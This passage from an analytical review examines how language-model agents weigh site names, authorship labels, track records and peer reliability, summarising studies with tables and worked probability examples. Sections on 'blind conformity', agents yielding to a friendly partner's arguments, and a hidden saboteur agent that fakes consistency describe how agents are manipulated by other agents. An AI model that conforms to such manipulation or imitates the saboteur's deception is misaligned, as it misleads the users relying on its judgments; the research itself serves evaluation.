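| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 to −19 |
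| arXiv | Research papers | +16 to +34 |
| Medium | Research papers | −26 to −5 |

Newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones. Together with Khan and colleagues' results on larger models, this suggests that these preferences won't disappear as models improve.

### How often a preferred site beats a better item

To measure the strength of these preferences, Song and colleagues also paired items that differed by exactly one requirement. They counted only the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, agents selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across agents and kinds of search). When the sites were swapped, they selected the worse item 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, they selected it 19% of the time.

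These percentages allow a rough comparison of the two weights. With neutral sites, the better item wins 81% of the time, so one requirement is worth ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45 in log-odds. When the worse item is on the preferred site and the better item is on the dispreferred one, the worse item wins 68% of the time, so the difference between the sites is worth 1.45 + ln(0.68/0.32) = 2.2. The sites' names and everything associated with them thus counted for about one and a half requirements. If the two effects add, the worse item should win 2.5% of the time when the sites are swapped, close to the 2% that Song and colleagues observed.

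The 68% isn't purely a measure of error, however. Of the 20 sites that appeared most often in product searches, most agents avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A Pinterest page may show a rug of the right size and colour, but the user wants to buy one. The requirements covered the type of product, its attributes and options, and its price, but not whether the user could order it from that page. An agent that passes over such a page may be using the site's name sensibly.

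Comparisons between sites of the same type are more informative. Agoda and Travelocity sell hotel rooms, as Booking.com does, yet both had negative scores in all 12 agents. The preferred and dispreferred groups also come from the same runs as the 68% figure, which may exaggerate the contrast somewhat but could hardly produce a gap as wide as 68% against 2%.

### The relabelling test

Matching does not show whether agents respond to a site's name or to something else about its listings, such as longer or clearer extracts. Song and colleagues tested this by swapping the sites' web addresses. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site, and removed every mention of the sites from the text. They showed the agent each pair with the original addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders, and made it choose one item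 each time.

Over the four presentations, each item appears under each address and in each position. An agent that ignores the address therefore chooses the item with the preferred address exactly half the time. The measure is the difference between the rates at which the agent chooses the two addresses, so a split of 60% to 40% counts as 20 percentage points.

Every agent chose the item with the preferred address more often in every kind of search. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, from 9 to 21 for research papers, and from 3 to 24 for accommodation, where three of the 12 results weren't statistically significant. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Maverick on products, where the model chose the item with the preferred address 82% of the time.

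In a separate test, Song and colleagues hid the sites' names and addresses in the original search results and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. For nine of the 11 agents tested, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change.

Both tests show that names influence agents' judgments. They can't show that agents rely on names too much, because an agent that doesn't know about the swap has no reason to distrust the address. If Walmart's listings are usually better than eBay's, a false Walmart address will also mislead an agent that weights names correctly.

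### Labels for human and AI authors

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined authorship labels, which many websites may soon have to display. The researchers collected answers to 150 health questions from both human professionals and GPT-4o. Each answer appeared in two versions, one labelled "Human Authored" and the other "AI-Generated". Forty people without medical training and eight language models rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 5.

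The people rated the answers 3.80 on average under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight language models also rated the same answers higher under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Yet both the people (3.85 against 3.62) and every language model rated the answers GPT-4o had actually written higher than the professionals' answers.

The study measured how much the "human" label affected raters' trust, but not whether the label was a good guide to reliability, because nobody checked whether the answers were medically correct. Raters trusted answers more when they were labeled "human", yet they trusted the text humans wrote less than GPT-4o's. They may have preferred GPT-4o's answers because those were better, or only because they liked the way language models write.

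Sun and colleagues also measured attention in several openly available models. Attention is a set of numbers that determines how much each part of the text contributes to the model's computation. It was denser on the label than on the answer, and denser on the human label than the AI label. But a meaningless placeholder label received the most attention, so attention is a poor measure of how much a label raises trust.

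Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, got a different result in a task with a known outcome. They showed 505 people and three language models comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each comment was labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. The people and models rated how logical the comments were, again from 1 to 5.

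People rated fallacious comments much higher when the label named a human author, averaging 3.35, compared with 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. They gave sound comments similar ratings under every label, about 3.8 on average, so the human label made them much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

The language models' ratings were much more stable. Labels had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. An agent can ignore a misleading label and still misjudge the content, though, and the models distinguished sound from fallacious comments less sharply than people who saw no label. Those people's ratings of the two kinds of comment differed by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

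GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that a reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, whereas checking a health answer takes outside knowledge. A label should carry less weight when a reader can settle the question from the content. The task wording may also have mattered, because Sun and colleagues asked about trust and Nahar and colleagues asked about logic.

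| Study | What the language models judged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Conflicting facts about fictional subjects | None |
| Khan and colleagues | News stories, papers and product offers | None |
| Song and colleagues | Search results | A proxy: requirements met, according to a language model |
| Sun and colleagues | Health answers | None |
| Nahar and colleagues | Arguments in news comments | Whether a comment contains a fallacy |

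Even Nahar and colleagues' outcome is imperfect, because expert annotators often disagree about fallacies in these comments. None of the five studies reports matching (G) for source labels.

### Choosing tools and collaborators

Agents usually see tools as a list of names and descriptions, and the tools' providers often write the descriptions. *BiasBusters*, a 2026 study by Blankenstein and others cited by Song and colleagues, found that when agents chose between tools with the same function, their choices were systematically biased by provider and by position in the list. If the tools are equivalent, this bias doesn't make the agent less accurate, although it may send most of the work to one provider. It becomes an error when the tools differ in quality and the agent still chooses by name or position.

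An agent has to use a tool's description to judge whether the tool can do the task, since a currency converter can't look up ferry times. The description may also praise the tool as fast or dependable. Any provider can write such praise, so it is a valid cue only if the providers of better tools praise them more. An agent that gives it weight rewards providers for rewording their descriptions instead of improving their tools. A tool's position in a list is a valid cue if whoever compiled the list put the best tools first, but not if the list is alphabetical.

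Song and colleagues' design would also work for tools. An evaluator could rotate the order of the tools to remove the effect of position, swap their names while leaving the descriptions in place, and add a line of praise to one description at a time. Tools are also easier to check than web pages, because the evaluator can run all of them, including those the agent did not choose, on tasks with known answers. The results would show how much weight each cue deserves.

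Agents sometimes don't recognize providers' names and have to use other cues. Khan and colleagues gave models real offers from competing Amazon sellers, most of them little known. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the other models did, and Mistral Nemo gave more to customers' ratings. When the prompt didn't say what mattered, GPT-4.1-Nano tended to choose sellers with high ratings. It picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time and the fastest delivery 54% of the time. The right weights depend on what the user wants, so they can't be determined from the offers alone.

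Labels can also affect how much an agent trusts its collaborators. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), four language models answered yes-or-no questions after reading answers from friends, experts or other language models. In one version, a person and another language model disagreed, and the researchers varied which of them was right. The study concludes that the models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. The extra weight is justified only if experts are right more often on the questions at hand, and some language models now outperform experts on many kinds of question.

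### Reputation when other information is missing

Names deserve the most weight when an agent knows little else, which is common in search. In one example from Song and colleagues, an agent had to find a machine-washable *Star Wars* children's outfit in baby blue for under $50. It had a listing from eBay and one from Walmart, and neither extract gave the colour or the price. It chose the Walmart listing because of "typical Walmart pricing". This is a reasonable use of reputation if Walmart's prices are in fact lower.

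There is some evidence that agents' rankings of sites are broadly sensible, at least for sites they often see. For the 20 sites that each agent saw most often, Song and colleagues compared each site's preference score with the average share of requirements that its items met. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for research papers. If the site's name were the only cue, this correlation would be close to the lens model's matching index (G). With 30 sites per agent, the correlation fell to 0.58 for products and 0.47 for accommodation.

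Agents can rank sites sensibly and still give that ranking too much weight compared with the listing itself. The preference scores come from items that met the same requirements, so the agents favoured good sites even when their listings were no better. This may be partly because the extracts left out information. To test this, Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both listings and repeated the choice between a preferred and a dispreferred shop.

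| Language model | Chose the preferred shop, original listings | Chose the preferred shop, same price added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |

The preference fell in all five models. In Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, assumptions about price seem to explain much of the preference. In Qwen3.5 27B, the name kept almost all its influence. That model may be making assumptions about other missing details, such as delivery times or the risk of counterfeits, or it may be giving the name more weight than it deserves. The choice rates can't show which explanation is right, because even a small remaining advantage can decide nearly every choice between similar items.

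In principle, reputation should count for less as direct evidence accumulates. In the ferry example, suppose that official sites are right 80% of the time on average and amateur sites 60%, and that the agent gives each average the same weight as ten past reports. Without a log of earlier reports, it should believe the tourist board. With the log, the board's estimated accuracy is (8 + 6)/20 = 70% and the resident's is (6 + 9)/20 = 75%, so the agent should believe the resident, though only just. After a hundred reports at the same rates, the estimates would be 62% and 87%, and the official name would hardly matter.

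## Track records: recognising who has been reliable and acting on it

In the ferry example, a log of twenty earlier reports was just enough to outweigh the tourist board's official name. Such a log helps an agent only if it can tell which source has done better and uses that when choosing. Several language models identify the better source almost perfectly but hardly use that knowledge in their choices.

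### Swapping two sources' records

*What Counts as Evidence?* uses 500 invented scenarios to test separately whether 13 language models recognise who has been reliable and whether they act on it. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10 a.m. Two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or the lower cabinet, and the model must choose the location that the evidence better supports for 2 p.m. The model also sees that one observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases that someone later checked, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swap the two track records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again in a fresh conversation.

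The swap effect is the change in how often the model sides with a given observer when that observer's record goes from weaker to stronger. If the model sides with the observer in 30% of scenarios when the observer has the weaker record and in 63% when the observer has the stronger one, the effect is 33 percentage points. A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always follows the better record scores 100. The researchers measured recognition by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports.

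| Language model | Recognised the better record | Effect of the swap on choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

These figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All eight models could identify who had the better record, but the effect on their choices covers the whole possible range. Occasional recognition errors don't explain the low values, because the effects barely changed when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which a model had named the better observer both before and after the swap. The models could also follow the task, choosing correctly 97% to 100% of the time when a trusted record of the binder's location at two o'clock settled the question.

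Some of the spread may come from how the models were run. The Qwen models had to answer without reasoning first, while GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and the other commercial models used their providers' own settings. Reasoning could help a model notice that the records matter, but this would explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol only if their settings led them to reason by different amounts.

The models also recognise track records less precisely than the scores of 99% and 100% suggest. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never said that the records were equal, GPT-5.4 said so 4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 32%. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol almost always said so, and they are also among the models that followed the records most. But a model can report a record accurately and still make little use of it. GPT-5.4 gave the exact number 95% of the time when asked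 how many of an observer's eight reports were right, but its swap effect was only 6 points.

### Unknown, disbelieved or unused

These results make it harder to interpret G as a measure of knowledge. In the earlier website example, two agents that rely only on the official label would both have a G of 0.45, even if the first has never worked out which sites have good records and the second can name those sites on request but leaves the records out of its ratings. The lens model equation can't distinguish them because it uses only the ratings. A clearer display of the records might help the first agent, but the second already has that information and needs a reason, or an instruction, to use it.

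An agent might also read the records correctly but doubt that they predict anything. The recognition question doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the past. An evaluator could also ask how likely each observer is to be right next time. An agent that answers "about the same" doesn't think the records are predictive, whereas one that answers "80% and 50%" and then ignores the difference is failing to act on its own belief.

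At least two of the Qwen models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, could use the records when prompted. Their swap effect rose to about 65 points after the researchers restated the facts and added a general rule for weighing them.

### When should a swap reverse the choice?

*What Counts as Evidence?* doesn't define a correct answer for the disputed scenarios, so the swap effect alone can't show whether a model uses the records well. A short calculation shows how informative the records are.

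Suppose that, before seeing a record, an agent considers every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s correct reports out of n, the observer's expected accuracy is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 8/10 = 0.8 for the observer who was right seven times out of eight, and 5/10 = 0.5 for the one who was right four times. There are only two cabinets and the observers disagree, so exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the observer with the better record are

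(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 4

or a probability of 80%. The other observer does no better than chance, so that report contributes nothing.

If nothing else is relevant, an agent should therefore side with the better record every time, and the swap should reverse every choice. Its confidence should change less. If it gives probabilities, it should put one location at 80% before the swap and 20% after, a difference of 60 points. GPT-6 Sol's 100 points don't measure its confidence, because even a slight preference can decide every forced choice.

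Eight reports per observer are also weak evidence about who is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, their 11 correct reports would still split seven to four, or more unevenly, about 28% of the time by chance. An agent that already has experience of similar observers should discount the difference further. Suppose similar observers are right 80% of the time on average, and the agent gives this average the weight of ten reports. The expected accuracies become 15/18 and 12/18, or 83% and 67%, and the odds fall from 4 to 2.5, which still favours the observer with the better record.

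The binder's earlier location can change the correct answer. Suppose the trusted record put the binder in the upper cabinet at ten, and only one binder in ten moves during the day. Before anyone reports, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the upper cabinet. If the observer with the better record then names the lower cabinet, the odds fall to 9 to 4, still in favour of the upper one. The agent should choose the upper cabinet whichever observer has the better record, so the correct swap effect is zero. Swapping the observers' records should reverse the answer only if more than one binder in five moves during the day.

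In the swap scenarios, both observers' reports were also missing part of the item's identifying tag. If there is an even chance that a report is about another binder and therefore uninformative, the better observer's effective accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.65, and the odds from 4 to about 1.9. A reversal would then make sense only if more than a third of binders moved.

Qwen3.8-27B's zero is defensible if things rarely move, and GPT-6 Sol's 100 if they often do. The two models answered the same scenarios, so they can't both be right, but the benchmark can't show which one is. Lengthening the records wouldn't help much. With 70 out of 80 against 40 out of 80, the odds rise only from 4 to about 6.5, because the better observer is still wrong one time in eight. A record of 79 out of 80, however, would give odds of 40 to 1, and a model that ignored it would be wrong under almost any assumption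 about how often binders are moved.

### Shared origins, event times and text order

Other parts of the benchmark test cues whose proper use is easier to establish, most importantly independence. In these scenarios, messengers only relay observations, so two messengers may be passing on the same observation or separate ones.

Whether two reports come from the same source can rightly change an agent's choice. Suppose the odds are again 9 to 1 that the binder stayed where it was, and two messengers relay that it has moved. If both heard it from the same observer, who is 80% accurate, the odds that it moved are 4 to 9, and the agent should keep to the old location. If they heard it from two independent observers, each 80% accurate, the odds are 16 to 9, because each observation multiplies them by 4, and the agent should switch.

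| Language model | Separate origins instead of a shared one | Report about noon instead of 8 a.m. | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 44 | −8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 52 | −44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 68 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 58 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 42 | 100 | 0 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in choices. GPT-5.4 barely used the observers' records, but it responded more strongly than any other model to whether reports had separate origins. Its neglect of records is therefore specific to that cue and doesn't reflect a general inability to weigh evidence.

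Most models rightly gave little or no weight to a second messenger who relayed the same observation, but Claude Opus 4.7 moved 10 points and Qwen3.6-27B moved 14. Claude also moved 17 points when a single messenger repeated the report.

The effect of the observers' origins depended on the other cues present. In a different set of scenarios, the researchers varied the origins together with the observers' records, which were either both good or both at chance level. The records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points and the origins moved them by less than 1, probably because the records nearly determined the choices on their own. In Claude Opus 4.7, separate origins mattered less when both observers had good records, an interaction that a weighted sum of the cues can't capture.

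Event time is judged against the trusted record of ten o'clock, so a report about eight o'clock is already out of date, while a report about noon could reflect a real change. All the models gave more weight to the later event, though Claude Opus 4.7 did so by only 25 points.

The researchers tested text order, which should have no influence, by changing which paragraph came first without changing the times in the text. Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured whichever paragraph came last, while InternVL3.5-14B, a smaller open model, favoured whichever came first by 39 points. Averages can hide such errors, as with GPT-5.4, whose effect of −14 combines almost no effect for early events with −26 for late ones.

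### Keeping score of collaborators

An agent that works repeatedly with the same collaborators can build its own records of their reliability. The formula from the binder example is the basis of the beta reputation system, which researchers developed for online trading and other networks long before language models. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts the system for language models that negotiate with each other.

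After each negotiation, the agent counts good and bad observations of every partner, such as a promise kept or an unexplained reversal. A program turns the counts into two shares that add up to 1, so a long negotiation with many observations carries no more weight than a short one. It then multiplies the old totals by 0.9, adds the new shares and calculates

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

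Multiplying by 0.9 makes old evidence fade. A partner who behaves well in 20 negotiations and badly in the next five ends up with a trust score of 0.55. Without fading, the score would be 0.78, and the agent would take much longer to react to the change. The drawback is that even long experience never produces near-certainty, because the totals can't add up to more than 10, which keeps trust between 0.08 and 0.92.

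A single score ignores the fact that a good programmer may be a poor historian. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, describe a memory that keeps a separate record of each peer for different kinds of task. It represents each question as a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal state. When a new question arrives, a peer's score is in effect a sum over past questions:

score = sum of (fading factor) × (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × (similarity to the new question)²

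If a peer was right on a question with a similarity of 0.9 and wrong on one with a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 before fading. The failure hardly counts because it happened on a different sort of question.

The memory also includes a table of which peers tend to succeed and fail together, so that an agent needn't treat their agreement as independent support. The entry for two peers rises when both do better, or both do worse, than the group average. But if every peer gets a question wrong, none differs from the average and the table records nothing, even though agreement is most misleading in this case.

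Feng and colleagues tested the memory in an environment where the reliable peer changes. It raised the peer-selection accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, from 46% to 71%. The memory can also choose a peer before anyone answers, and in tests on unfamiliar kinds of task this did better than a majority vote or always using the best single peer. The memory needs feedback afterwards on which answers were right, and its accuracy rose with the share of answers that received it.

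### When the reliable peer is suddenly wrong

Often nobody provides that feedback. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that see five earlier questions and each peer's answers, but not whether the answers were correct. The agent has to judge those answers itself to work out which peers did well. It then gets a new question with the peers' answers and, in some versions, their reasoning.

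In the simplest experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained small language models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded correct final answers. They then changed how the peers behaved. In one test, the peer that had always been right was wrong and the other was right. In another, both were wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics problems.

| Situation | Accuracy when the agent sees only the peers' answers | Accuracy when it also sees their reasoning |
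|---|---|---|
| Peers behave as before | 73% | 87% |
| Peers flipped | 62% | 81% |
| Both peers wrong | 5% | 49% |

An agent that relied on the peers' histories should have done very badly when the peers flipped. Across all eight comparisons, which included a second model and programming problems, accuracy fell by at most 11 points, and in three it rose. The agents were mostly judging the new answers and paying little attention to who gave them.

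That isn't always a fault, because reputation should count for less when the agent can judge the content directly, as with the hotel sites. When the agent could see the reasoning, it found the right answer 81% of the time, even though that answer came from a peer who had never been right before.

The results with two wrong peers are more worrying. After similar training without peers, the same model solved 65% of the problems, so seeing two wrong answers cost it almost all of the ability it had alone. Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity. Their training probably contributed to it, because one of the two peers had always been right, so the model could always succeed by adopting one of their answers. An agent trained with peers who sometimes all failed might have stayed more independent.

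To make agents use the histories, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the history and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. The agent therefore can't base the profile on how convincing the new answers look. Even without extra training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on programming problems from 50% to 76% when it saw only the peers' answers, and from 66% to 74% when it also saw their reasoning.

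When Zhou and colleagues added a reward for naming the reliable peer, it helped only with two separate stages. There, it raised accuracy to 100% on both the mathematics and the programming problems when the reasoning was visible. In a single stage, it lowered accuracy in all four comparisons because the agent learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers.

Larger models also show a gap between recognising a reliable peer and being influenced by it. In a harder test, four peers answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. One peer was always right, and the other three argued for plausible wrong answers. The agents first wrote a profile that named the most reliable peer, then saw only the peers' answers.

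| Language model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Accuracy with peers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 97% | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 87% | 71% | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 86% | 98% | 67% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were equally good at identifying the reliable peer, but Gemini relied on that peer much more. Compared with answering alone, Gemini's accuracy rose 12 points when the peer was right and fell 19 points when the peer was wrong. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose 8 points and fell about 1. The test had only 90 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemini's 19-point drop is too large to be chance.

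Gemini's loss doesn't show that it trusted the peer too much. Under a uniform prior, a peer that has answered five out of five questions correctly has an expected accuracy of 6/7, or 86%, the same as Gemini's accuracy alone. So when the two disagree, Gemini has no general reason to prefer its own answer. The flip hurts any agent that uses records, because the experimenter made the record misleading. Something similar could happen outside the laboratory if a collaborator's software changes, or if an attacker behaves well until others rely on it.

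An agent also needs subject knowledge to judge a peer's record when the past answers aren't marked right or wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable peer about half the time and Qwen 3-8B about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. An agent that can't answer the old questions has trouble telling which peers got them right, so it may find records hardest to judge in the subjects where it most needs help.

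### Trust without a track record

Some agents become easier to persuade even when their partner has done nothing to show it is reliable. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each hold short friendly conversations with a copy of itself. In other versions, the model instead read a prepared conversation or an instruction that described a trusted partner. The partner then argued against the model's usual answer to a contested question.

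The arguments were identical each time, yet the models generally gave in more often after the friendly exchange or the instruction. Friendliness is not a valid cue to whether an argument is sound, so no track record could justify this kind of conformity.

Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a trust questionnaire designed for human couples and a series of investment games. The questionnaire scores were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with the models' behaviour, depending on how trust was built. The models are now old, and the study did not establish whether any partner deserved trust, but the result fits the earlier evidence that stated preferences predict behaviour poorly.

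### A hidden saboteur

Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents can benefit from trust based on experience. In their test, five parties negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, with four options for each issue. Every party has a private score for each option and a minimum total score that it should accept. A deal needs four of the five votes. One party secretly wants no deal but behaves like an ordinary negotiator with its own demands.

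The same parties play 20 games of up to 15 rounds each. After every game, each agent rates the others from 0 to 1, using the beta formula, a rubric of five behaviours, or its own criteria. Only the ratings carry over to the next game. In every game, at least seven of the 1,024 possible deals would satisfy all four honest parties.

In the setting with one hard bargainer and three honest parties who were more flexible, Grok-4.1-Fast agents rated the saboteur below everyone else in at least 91% of assessments. But agents with ratings alone reached a deal no more often than agents without any, which did so in 45.5% of games.

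Sarker and colleagues then replayed the games with the same ratings and added instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting.

| How the agents rated each other | Deals with ratings only | Deals with the same ratings and instructions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 |
| Rubric of five behaviours | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 |
| The agents' own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 |

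Since the ratings were the same, better recognition can't explain the gain. The instructions alone can't fully explain it either. When Sarker and colleagues kept the instructions but set every rating to a neutral 0.5, agents made deals in 49.0% of games. With random ratings, they made deals in 55.5%. That was not significantly higher than with no ratings, but it means the real ratings had a smaller lead over random ratings than over neutral ones. In the other setting, with two hard bargainers, the gain from the replay was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

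The agents' private reasoning shows where they failed to use what they knew. A deal can pass with one vote against it, but the saboteur nearly always casts that vote, so any honest party can block the deal by voting no. Many games failed because a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable offer from an honest party, hoping for a better one, while the saboteur also voted no. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's vote made its own decisive. Some agents instead concluded that the deal was lost anyway, so they might as well reject it.

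The ratings did influence which offers the agents accepted. Among offers that met the voter's minimum, the acceptance rate was 9 to 40 points higher for those from trusted parties than for those from distrusted ones. A test like the record swap would have shown that trust clearly affected how agents judged a proposal. But the agents missed that trust also bore on how everyone else would vote. So an agent can recognise a cue, let it affect a judgment and still fail to draw the conclusion that matters for its decision.

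Gemini-2.5-Flash was even better than Grok at finding the saboteur when it used its own criteria. With two hard bargainers, it identified the saboteur in 98% of assessments, compared with 75% to 89% for Grok. But in that setting, adding the instructions raised or lowered its rate of agreement by at most 4 points. When Gemini's agents cast the vote that sank an acceptable deal, they ignored or set aside their ratings 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's. Sarker and colleagues tried only one set of instructions, so others might work better for Gemini.

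The problem may also matter less for models that reach agreement easily. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in about 95% of games without any ratings, so Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Grok and Gemini, which had more room to improve.

### The criteria that agents declared

When agents used their own criteria, they also listed those criteria with approximate weights. Sarker and colleagues sorted the lists into categories. The figures below are for the setting with two hard bargainers and ratings without instructions.

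| Declared criterion | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with stated priorities | 53% | 38% |
| Willingness to compromise | 22% | 35% |

Constructive proposals received roughly another tenth of the weight, and obstruction at most 3.3%. The two models' weights were closer together with the instructions. An agent typically moved about 30% of its weight to different categories from one game to the next, although the saboteur stayed the same throughout.

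Half of Grok's declared weight thus went to a cue that the saboteur was trying to fake, because the saboteur was instructed to keep its explanations consistent with its public role. Blocking deals is harder to hide, since that is the saboteur's purpose, but honest hard bargainers block many deals too. With the rubric, which mostly measures obstruction, Grok found the saboteur in 96% to 97% of assessments, more often than with its own criteria, while Gemini's rate fell from 98% to between 74% and 77%.

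The agents reported these weights, but may have used different ones in their actual ratings. The saboteur's identity is known and every vote and proposal was recorded, so an evaluator could calculate the agents' G and check whether consistency should have had half the weight.

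## Consistency: separating noise from systematic use of cues

Agent B's consistency (R_s) was 0.40, so the cues explained only 16% of the variance in its ratings. Averaging repeated runs would reduce only the random part of the other 84%, and R_s doesn't measure how large that part is.

The name "consistency" can be confusing here. Kaufmann and colleagues describe R_s both as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and as the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of a regression on the cues. The lens model equation uses only the correlation, so a judge can repeat every decision exactly and still have an R_s of zero.

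### How a repeatable agent gets a low R_s

Suppose an agent trusts official sources on legal questions and local residents on practical ones, and distrusts each on the other's subject. Half the sources are official, half the questions are legal, and source type is unrelated to subject. Official sources and residents each get high ratings half the time and low ratings the other half. Neither source type nor subject predicts the ratings on its own, so R_s is 0. If the evaluator adds the product of the two cues to the regression, R_s rises to 1.

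A cutoff lowers R_s less. If an agent accepts every source with an above-average record and rejects all others, and the records follow a bell curve, its R_s is 0.80. Karelaia and Hogarth found the same average for people, so a judge with an average R_s could still be applying a rule with perfect consistency.

The agent may also use a cue that nobody listed. *MARO* (2026) cites an experiment by Marioriyad and others in which metadata added to a prompt changed language models' verdicts, usually without the models acknowledging it. An evaluator who chooses cues by reading an agent's explanations would miss such an influence.

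The effect of wording and order on R_s depends on whether they shift all ratings equally. If every prompt has the same wording and it raises all ratings by ten points, R_s doesn't change. R_s falls if the wording raises some sources' ratings more than others', or if wording and order vary from case to case and the agent responds to them.

### A procedure for separating the causes

1. Repeat identical prompts. Get two ratings of each source in separate conversations and correlate them. Two runs share everything except the random part, so this correlation, r, is the repeatable share of the variance, and 1 − r is noise.
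2. Vary irrelevant features. Get another rating of each source with a new wording and order. If these ratings correlate with the earlier ones at less than r, the difference is the share due to wording and order.
3. Add interactions and curves to the regression, such as the product of label and subject, and test it on new sources. Any extra variance it explains comes from how the agent combines the listed cues.
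4. Inspect residual agreement (C). The variation that remains is repeatable, survives rewording and doesn't follow the listed cues. It probably comes from unlisted cues, and C helps to show whether they are valid.

Here are some invented results for agent B. Each row's share is the increase over the row above.

| Measurement | Result | Share of variance | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_s² with a weighted sum | 0.16 | 16% | Listed cues, added up |
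| R_s² with interactions and curves | 0.30 | 14% | Listed cues, combined in other ways |
| Correlation between reworded runs | 0.50 | 20% | Unlisted cues |
| Correlation between identical runs (r) | 0.70 | 20% | Wording and order |
| Total | 1 | 30% | Noise |

In this version of agent B, noise makes up 30% of the variance, far less than the 84% that the original regression left unexplained.

If C is positive, the evaluator should look for the missing cue before trying to suppress its influence. A C near zero suggests an irrelevant influence, such as search rank where rank has no validity, and a negative C suggests that a valid cue is being weighted in the wrong direction.

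Noise pulls C towards zero. In the table, unlisted cues account for only 20 of the 70 percentage points that the fuller regression leaves unexplained. If the part of the ratings due to unlisted cues had a correlation of 0.5 with the unexplained part of the criterion, C would be 0.5 × √(0.20/0.70) = 0.27. The evaluator should therefore calculate C from ratings averaged over many runs and wordings.

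Some shortcuts make it hard to separate noise from systematic use of cues. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tested whether language models can tell if a document is current, sent each recurring prompt once and reused the reply. This saves money, but in a test of repeatability it would produce an r of 1 whatever the language model did. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates question difficulty from prompt sensitivity, but it uses one run per wording, so it counts any noise as sensitivity. For an agent that searches the web, the evaluator should also repeat some cases with the same saved pages, to separate changes in the search results from changes in the agent's judgment.

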